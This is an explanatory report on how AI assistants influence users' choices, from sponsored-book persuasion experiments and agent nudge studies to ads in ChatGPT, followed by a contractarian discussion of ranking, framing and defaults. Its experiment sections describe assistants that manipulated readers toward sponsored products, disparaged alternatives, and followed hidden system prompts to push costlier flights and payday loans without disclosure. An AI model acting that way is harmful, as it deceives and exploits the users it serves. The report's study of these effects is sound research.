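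## How much do AI assistants steer the people who use them?

Anyone can time how long it takes to leave a pension plan, because the default is the same for the whole firm and stays put until somebody changes it. It is harder to inspect an AI assistant, a conversational or agentic AI system that finds, describes, ranks or selects options for a user. Suppose Mary asks one to find her a health plan. It can affect what she ends up with at six points:

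1. Which plans it retrieves, since she is unlikely to pick one she never hears of.
2. How many of them it shows her.
3. The order in which it lists them.
4. How it words each one, for example whether Gold is "the fullest protection" or "the most expensive".
5. Which plan it recommends, if any.
6. What it does if she says nothing more. One assistant might renew Bronze, while another might wait for an answer.

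It may also steer her with its questions. If it asks whether she worries about large medical bills, but not whether her budget is tight, Gold will look better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this, but only with simulated shoppers, which are unreliable stand-ins for people.

Everyone in Carolyn's cafeteria sees the same display, which customers can discuss and a researcher can photograph. An AI assistant writes its answer for Mary alone. It may give a different answer if she asks again a minute later, and it may draw on a long record of what she has told it. She can't easily find out whether her neighbour got the same advice.

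In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it).

The second probability is clear enough when a seller pays, because it refers to the answer the assistant would have given without payment. It is less clear for unpaid answers, because every answer has some wording and order and can only be compared with another arrangement, as in the cafeteria example.

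### An assistant that sells books

The best evidence from human users comes from two experiments in early 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Those who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

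| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

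Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Putting those books first in the chat raised the share modestly, and the difference from the search engine was not statistically significant. Telling the assistant to persuade users added another 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

The assistants praised the sponsored books and tailored the pitch to the reader, but they also criticized the alternatives. They attached caveats to the other books far more often, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book. Conversations with more of these caveats and more perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives were also more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the use of each tactic was left to the models. The assistants rarely invented facts outright.

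The labels and warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be a drop of about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of participants choosing sponsored books. The comparison also spans two experiments run two weeks apart. Telling the assistant to hide its intentions reduced its influence much more, because the assistant toned down its sales talk.

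Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. People whom the assistant had talked into a randomly sponsored book therefore valued it about as much as people who had chosen with less interference. This kind of selling would meet the as-judged-by-themselves criterion, as both of Mary's default health plans did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion, including the one that had seen labels from the start, but barely changed in the group that had used the search engine.

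Most participants took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so they probably didn't care much which book they got. A patient choosing an operation might resist more, or might trust the assistant more. The experiment shows what an assistant can do in one short session when somebody instructs it to sell. Without that instruction, the same models described sponsored and unsponsored books similarly.

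### Whose instructions does the assistant follow?

Companies that build products on a language model give it instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as travel assistants whose system prompts mentioned sponsoring airlines, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53 percent.

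Newer models were no more resistant. The two highest rates, 81 and 73 percent, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026. When the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it, the open models still mentioned the sponsored one in 42 percent of trials. In 72 percent of those cases, they did not make the sponsorship clear.

Asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation cut the share of sponsored recommendations to 1 percent for the open models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. A traveller who suspects a conflict of interest can easily make this request, but in the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people the assistant tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. A comparison table may also do little when the product itself is the problem. When a user described being in financial distress and the system prompt favoured payday lenders, the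 open models promoted such loans in 96 percent of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The travel and loan experiments measured what the models recommended, not what travellers or borrowers would have done.

Assistants can also shift opinions. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters. Like the book experiment, this shows how well a model argues when its task is to persuade. Qiu and Mei cite 2025 work by Tohidi and colleagues in which framings written by a language model changed attitudes although the facts stayed the same. This finding is closer to nudging, because the doctor who says "90 percent alive" instead of "10 percent dead" also changes only the frame.

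### When the AI makes the choice

An agent that shops for Mary can itself respond to the layout of a website. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In each trial, an agent opened the pages of two similar products in an online shop and put one in the basket. The researchers sometimes added a line to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from Wirecutter, a product-review site. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

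The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection in the main experiment.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
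| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Some of these responses, which Cherep and colleagues call biases, may be sensible. The agents knew nothing about what the user wanted, and if two kettles look alike, buying the cheaper or better-rated one is a reasonable guess. One of the most effective added lines was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is not a nudge because it significantly changes the buyer's incentives.

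Position is a better test, because a kettle is no better or worse for being seen first. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw. When the researchers matched ratings and prices, most of the other models tended to choose the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 percentage points less likely to choose a product it had seen first, while GPT-5 showed no significant effect. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model of the same generation, showed an effect of 44 percentage points, so newer models are not necessarily less affected by position.

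Telling the agent about the user greatly changed its choices. In tests on six of the models, the added recommendations lost nearly all their influence when the agent read that the user distrusts experts, and price dominated the choice when it read that she was on a tight budget. This helps someone like Edna, who can write instructions for her own default. But the agents tended to treat one stated preference as the only one, though a person on a tight budget may still pay a little more for a kettle that doesn't leak.

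### Preselected groceries

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested more recent models on defaults. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller model from each company (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). The 3,600 agents operated an ordinary shop website through a browser and each picked one of two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta, making 21,600 choices in total. For some agents the shop had preselected a product, and for others it marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with high reasoning effort.

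| Share choosing the target product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Product marked as most satisfying to customers | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened the effect of other customers' opinions, though models differed widely. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, no more than chance, compared with 84 percent without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction mark every time, with or without reasoning.

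Halimeh and colleagues note that the agents followed both nudges more than people did in the experiment they modelled theirs on. But an agent that knows nothing else about two cartons of milk has a good reason to take the one that customers like better, and no strong reason to change a preselected carton. The results would be more troubling if the user had asked for the cheapest milk and the agent had kept a more expensive default. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

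### Listings written for machines

If agents respond to such cues, sellers have a reason to supply them. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) use "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. For instance, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing that already shows people the reviews. A mecha-nudge leaves the agent's options open, unlike prompt injection, which plants hostile instructions for the model to obey.

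Frey and Ethayarajh examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each listing, then trained another model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. If the text raises the probability the model gives to GPT-5-mini's decision from 0.5 to 0.8, it contains log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits of usable information. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more on average than earlier ones, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, the corresponding change was small or absent.

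The increase did not appear in regulated text used for comparison, or in categories such as art, where buyers dislike AI, so a general change in writing style is a less likely explanation. Still, the data are observational, and sellers may have copied successful listings without thinking about machines. More usable information also doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to buy, since it may just as well make a rejection easier to predict. The study shows that listings have become easier for a model to sort, but not that any shopper has ended up with a worse product.

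A "Sponsored" label does seem to deter agents more than people. According to research summarized in *Ads for Agents* (2026), the label makes an agent less likely to select an item, whereas people in the book experiment mostly ignored it. The effect on the agent is weaker if its system prompt describes it as working for a booking platform.

### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its Free and Go tiers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labeled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Users can turn off this personalization. Free users see ads by default but can opt out of them entirely if they accept fewer messages a day.

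EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model proposes ads based on the chat, while a separate system writes the reply. The ads therefore depend on the conversation, even if they don't influence the answer.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two advertising-technology firms would help sell the unused ad space.

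In February, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. By August, it was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The later change concerns what advertisers may sell, and does not by itself show that their ads now appear beside medical questions.

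Other companies have made different choices about ads. According to Qiu and Mei's account of official documents in May 2026, Microsoft put ads below Copilot's answers, and Google could put them above, below or, in some countries, within its AI Overviews. Perplexity said that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented service that sold ad space inside the generated text, which is roughly what the book experiment simulated.

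Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit in which four researchers created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, regardless of race. The odds of getting ads fell by 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an extra $10,000 would lower them by about 18 percent. This pattern could arise without anyone deciding to aim ads at poorer people, for example if more advertisers bid for the topics those accounts discussed.

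Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing a subject, redirecting what a user does next, and shaping her preferences over the long run. They find only scattered demonstrations that the deeper levels are feasible. The idea that years of conversation with an assistant will change what Mary wants is still conjecture, and a shopping task with a median length of 11 minutes can't test it.

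OpenAI's claim that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers is easier to test. Researchers could ask ChatGPT to recommend hotels before and after a chain starts to advertise, and check whether it recommends that chain more often. But a new campaign may also bring the chain more press coverage, which could change the answers even if the ads don't. OpenAI could rule this out by delaying some campaigns at random and letting outside researchers compare the answers.

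## How should an AI assistant frame, order and preselect options?

An AI assistant has to put some option first, even if it carries no advertising. Suppose Nora, who rents a flat in Dublin, gives an assistant a list of twelve broadband plans and asks which one she should get. Only four are serious candidates, because each of the other eight is worse than one of those four in some respect and better in none.

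| Plan | Speed (Mbps) | Monthly price | Minimum term | Total if she leaves after 8 months | Total after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | €25 | 24 months | €600 | €600 |
| Flex | 100 | €38, plus €30 to set up | None | €334 | €942 |
| Fast | 500 | €45 | 24 months | €1,080 | €1,080 |
| Gigabit | 1,000 | €75 | 12 months | €900 | €1,800 |

Anyone who leaves before the minimum term ends pays for the remaining months.

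A contractarian has less to object to here than in a canteen, because Nora asked for advice, chose where to get it and can ignore it. Advice she requested, like advice from a dietician she pays, isn't paternalistic just because it influences her. Sugden made this point about navigation devices, mechanics and chefs. Applying it to AI assistants is an inference, but his argument doesn't require the adviser to be human.

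### What has Nora agreed to?

People who hire an adviser don't agree to everything the adviser might do. The nudge debate was mostly about canteens and pensions, so the limits suggested here for AI assistants are also inferences from it.

The company that built the assistant may have decided to show at most three plans, with the "best overall" at the top. Nora didn't ask for three and may not know about the limit. She can't reasonably object to having a limit, since an answer has to stop somewhere, but her request hardly covers a setting she can't see or change.

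The assistant might also pursue a goal she never mentioned. For example, it might put Basic first because a slower connection would discourage her from playing games until two in the morning, though she asked only about broadband and not about her sleep. She might be grateful, but she would have the same complaint as Jane in the canteen, that somebody else had decided what was wrong with her habits.

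What Nora has agreed to is less clear when the assistant draws on what it knows about her. Months of saved conversations might show that she worries about money at the end of each month and shops for games at weekends. If the assistant treated the worry as her true preference and the games as a lapse, it would be doing preference purification with better data. The extra data would show more precisely how her wishes vary, but not which of them to follow.

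Paid placement goes furthest beyond Nora's request. When a broadband company pays to be listed first, the assistant is also working for the company, which wants something different from it than she does. A "Sponsored" label discloses this conflict, but in the book experiment labels and a warning did little to change what people chose. A contractarian therefore has reason to ask for more than a label, such as keeping payments out of the ranking.

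### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2024) is more optimistic about what software could do for people like Nora. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, he argues that many consumers lack information or suffer from behavioural biases, and so harm their future selves. He calls these harms internalities. "Choice engines", AI systems that help people choose, could save them money and time and prevent harm to their health. For example, Nora may notice that Basic costs only €25 a month and forget that she might move. If she leaves after eight months, her future self will pay €400 for 16 months of broadband she cannot use. A choice engine could rank the plans by what each is likely to cost her in total.

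In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) considers choice engines that the law authorizes or even requires, as well as those that people seek out. These engines might also take account of externalities, the costs that people impose on others, and might nudge or require consumers to do the same. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes, for example, an engine that steers shoppers towards products that are better for the climate and often cheaper to run. Sunstein classes this as libertarian paternalism because the consumer keeps the final choice, and he concedes that some people will still resist it.

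He wants a high degree of freedom of choice and personalization because consumers care about different things. He warns that "coarse" engines, which give everyone similar advice, could repeat the faults of mass interventions. He also calls for legal safeguards because ill-informed or self-interested people might use the engines to exploit consumers, and the engines themselves might deceive or manipulate.

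Another risk on his list is that choice engines may have biases of their own, including some that nobody has named yet. One known bias is that some shopping agents favour whichever product they are shown first. A developer could check for this by giving the assistant Nora's twelve plans in several orders and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

Sunstein's most recent statement of the case, *Liberal AI* (2026), presents choice engines as compatible with the liberalism of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly on the ground that individuals know their own situation best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works", since if people should be free to choose because they know best, an engine that knows better removes the reason for their freedom.

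The difficulty is real for anyone who defends choice in that way, but much less serious for a contractarian. Sugden addresses Jane because the advice affects her, and a more accurate prediction of her welfare doesn't change that.

Sunstein and a contractarian would agree about much of Nora's case. She would rather pay less for the same service and has overlooked the charge for leaving early, so both would want the assistant to mention the charge. They would disagree if she had read all the totals and still wanted Fast, which costs €480 more than Basic over two years, even though Basic is quick enough for everything she does. A choice engine might keep Basic at the top to correct for her optimism about how much speed she will use. A contractarian would want some sign that Nora herself sees this as a mistake. A legally required engine raises the same problem as the order to taxi drivers, because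 Nora would not have chosen it.

### Four ways to order the plans

The table applies the contractarian test to four rules the assistant could follow. The entries are inferred from arguments about nudges, and none of the writers has proposed these rules for AI.

| Rule | What Nora has agreed to | What the assistant must know | What it should disclose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by its view of her welfare | Advice, but not the standard behind it | Her circumstances, and how much each feature is worth to her | Its assumptions about her and the weight it gives each feature | It replaces her trade-offs with its own |
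| Rank by criteria she states | Those criteria | Accurate details of every plan | How it applied the criteria, and any plans it left out | She forgets something that matters |
| Random order | Very little, unless she asked for a plain list | Only which plans are available | That the order means nothing | She has to do the work, or takes the first plan |
| Ask a question first | Answering it, if she chooses to | Which missing fact could change the answer | Why it is asking | The question steers or tires her |

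To rank the plans by Nora's welfare, the assistant has to put a price on speed. If it values every extra 100 Mbps at €4 a month, Basic ranks first. At €5 Fast ranks first, and at €7 Gigabit does. Nothing in the list of plans determines this figure, and Nora may never have had one in mind. Without it, the assistant can still set aside the eight plans that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. It should tell her that it has done so, in case she has a reason for wanting one of them, such as a provider she trusts.

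Suppose she instead asks for the cheapest plan that can handle video calls. The assistant puts Basic first, this time ranking the plans by her own standard. But Flex is cheaper for anyone who stays less than 15 months, and if she moves out after eight, Basic will cost her €266 more. The assistant would serve her badly if it followed her words exactly and didn't mention the minimum term.

Random order is the worst option for this task, because if Nora took the first plan without reading further, she would have a two-in-three chance of getting one of the eight inferior ones. It is still useful when two plans tie on her criteria, because the assistant can order those two at random and tell her that it did.

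Asking how long she expects to stay looks better than any of these. Suppose that a quarter of the people who want a cheap plan move after eight months and the rest stay for two years. If the assistant recommends Basic to everyone, they pay €600 on average. If it asks first and recommends Flex to those who will move, the average falls to €533.50. The movers save €266 each, and the others lose only a few seconds answering. An economist could recommend the question to all of them, whereas a personalized pension default left some employees worse off.

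Questions can also steer Nora towards Fast, as they could steer Mary towards Gold, and the assistant has to stop asking at some point. A reasonable rule is to ask only when a plausible answer would change the recommendation, and to let her skip the question.

### Wording and preselection

How the assistant describes the plans matters under every rule. "€25 a month" and "€600 over two years" describe the same contract, but the first sounds cheaper. The assistant can easily give both, as Thomas's doctor could. It can also list the same facts about each plan in the same order, which would make it harder to dwell on one plan's strengths and the others' faults, as the persuasive assistants did with books.

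If the assistant can place orders, it also needs a rule for what happens when Nora stops replying. Suppose her current contract ends on Friday, after which her provider will charge €55 a month. She asked only for a recommendation, so her silence doesn't authorize the assistant to switch her to another plan, even though waiting will cost her money. In its first answer, it could warn her about Friday and offer to move her to Flex, which she can leave at any time, if she gives no further instructions by then. If she accepts, she has chosen the default herself.

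### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, comes close to the contractarian view on some of these points. OpenAI last revised the rules on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. This is useful when Nora forgets to mention that she may move, but it also gives the model room to decide what she ought to want.

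OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may raise facts and consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This is similar to Sugden's objection to relying on latent preferences.

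According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should also approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume she wants one just because it thinks she would like to hear it.

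OpenAI has been less strict about defaults and memory. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". Even a hint, such as something in a user's history, can override instructions at that level. This makes a default easy to escape, but Nora may lose one she liked because the model misread a hint. Mowshowitz summarizes the new guidance on context as telling models to avoid overgeneralizing and, where possible, to use what they know about a user silently or naturally. It's fine for the assistant to silently leave meat out of a vegetarian's recipes, but if it moves Fast up the list because Nora once mentioned a game, she can't correct the inference unless it tells her.

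A larger problem is that the chain of command ranks the instructions in a developer's system prompt above the user's. In the 2025 document, OpenAI defended this latitude by trusting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out to competitors. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Customers will notice if a comparison site's assistant refuses to discuss prices, and may well switch to a competitor, but they are much less likely to switch because of hidden instructions that put Fast above Basic.

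An earlier rule addresses this more directly. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that the February 2025 version forbade developers to present the model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, or to steer users by selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentions "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Maginative's examples concern climate policy and taxation, so extending the rule to broadband is an inference, but a hidden preference for one provider seems to be the sort of agenda it describes.

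Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including those Claude would not make, and treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This test would catch a hidden sponsor but not open condescension, since an assistant could be comfortable saying that it had put Basic first because people like Nora waste money.

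These documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so Nora can't assume that her assistant does.

### What EU law covers

European law is stricter about deception than about paternalism. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to oversell Fast might meet every condition except the last, because it is doubtful that €480 over two years counts as significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover an assistant that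 manipulated people in financial distress into taking payday loans.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't require proof of significant harm. The Act defines platforms as services that store content from their users and spread it to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks, so an assistant that answers Nora privately may fall outside the ban.

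Ordinary consumer law may help Nora more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that do not clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a seller can't treat a preselected option as consent to an extra charge. If a broadband company's own assistant added router insurance at €5 a month and left her to remove it, she could claim the money back.

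The EU's 2018 Electronic Communications Code adopted something close to ranking by stated criteria for broadband. National authorities must ensure free access to at least one independent tool for comparing internet services. The tool must treat providers equally, base its comparison on clear and objective criteria, and warn users if it doesn't cover the whole market. These duties don't apply to every chatbot that someone asks about broadband, but a developer could adopt them voluntarily.

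None of these laws would stop an honest assistant from putting Basic first because it thinks that is good for Nora, if it told her that was the reason. The developer and Nora still have to decide whether it should.

### When a request conflicts with a resolution

Suppose that in January, after reading her bank statement, Nora told the assistant that she spends too much and would never pay more than €40 a month for broadband. In March she asks it to order Gigabit at €75 a month, which would put her €420 over her limit across the 12-month term.

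Under Sugden's critique, Nora's resolution is no more her real judgement than her order is. She may have been unusually anxious in January, just as she may be unusually excited in March. If she is one continuing person, like the man with the lottery ticket, she made a resolution and has now dropped it, so the assistant should place the order.

OpenAI's new Spec has a similar case, in which a user is about to send an angry email that he may regret. The model can help him reflect, but the decision remains his. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The email case is fairly easy because the user usually loses nothing by waiting until morning, whereas the price may go up if Nora waits. But her order is less final than his email, because EU consumers can normally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days,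 though they may have to pay for the days they used.

If she hasn't said how to enforce the limit, one reminder seems right. The assistant could tell her that in January she set a €40 limit and that Gigabit costs €75, then ask whether she still wants Gigabit. If she says yes, it should place the order and not ask again. Asking whether she really wants to break her promise would put more pressure on her without telling her anything new.

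The case is different if Nora asked in January to be stopped, because she would then have acknowledged a self-control problem by acting on it, like the gamblers who press the panic button. *Self++* (Piumsomboon 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, describes a mild version of such a tool, a calendar that highlights a person's recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before she overrides her planned rest days. She can always override them. Piumsomboon also concedes that "choosing what to make legible is itself a normative act". If the assistant reminds Nora of her limit but not of her February message saying that her connection was too slow for work, it is using her own words selectively to steer her.

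Most of the difficulty would disappear if the assistant asked her, when she made the resolution, what it should do if she later changed her mind. She could choose a reminder, a day's wait or a refusal that lasts until a date she sets. A refusal would protect her only weakly, because she could order Gigabit from the provider's website in a few minutes, but at least she would have agreed to it. The resolution should also have an expiry date. Otherwise, ten years after setting the limit in a bad January, she could still be getting reminders, even though €40 may no longer buy any broadband by then.
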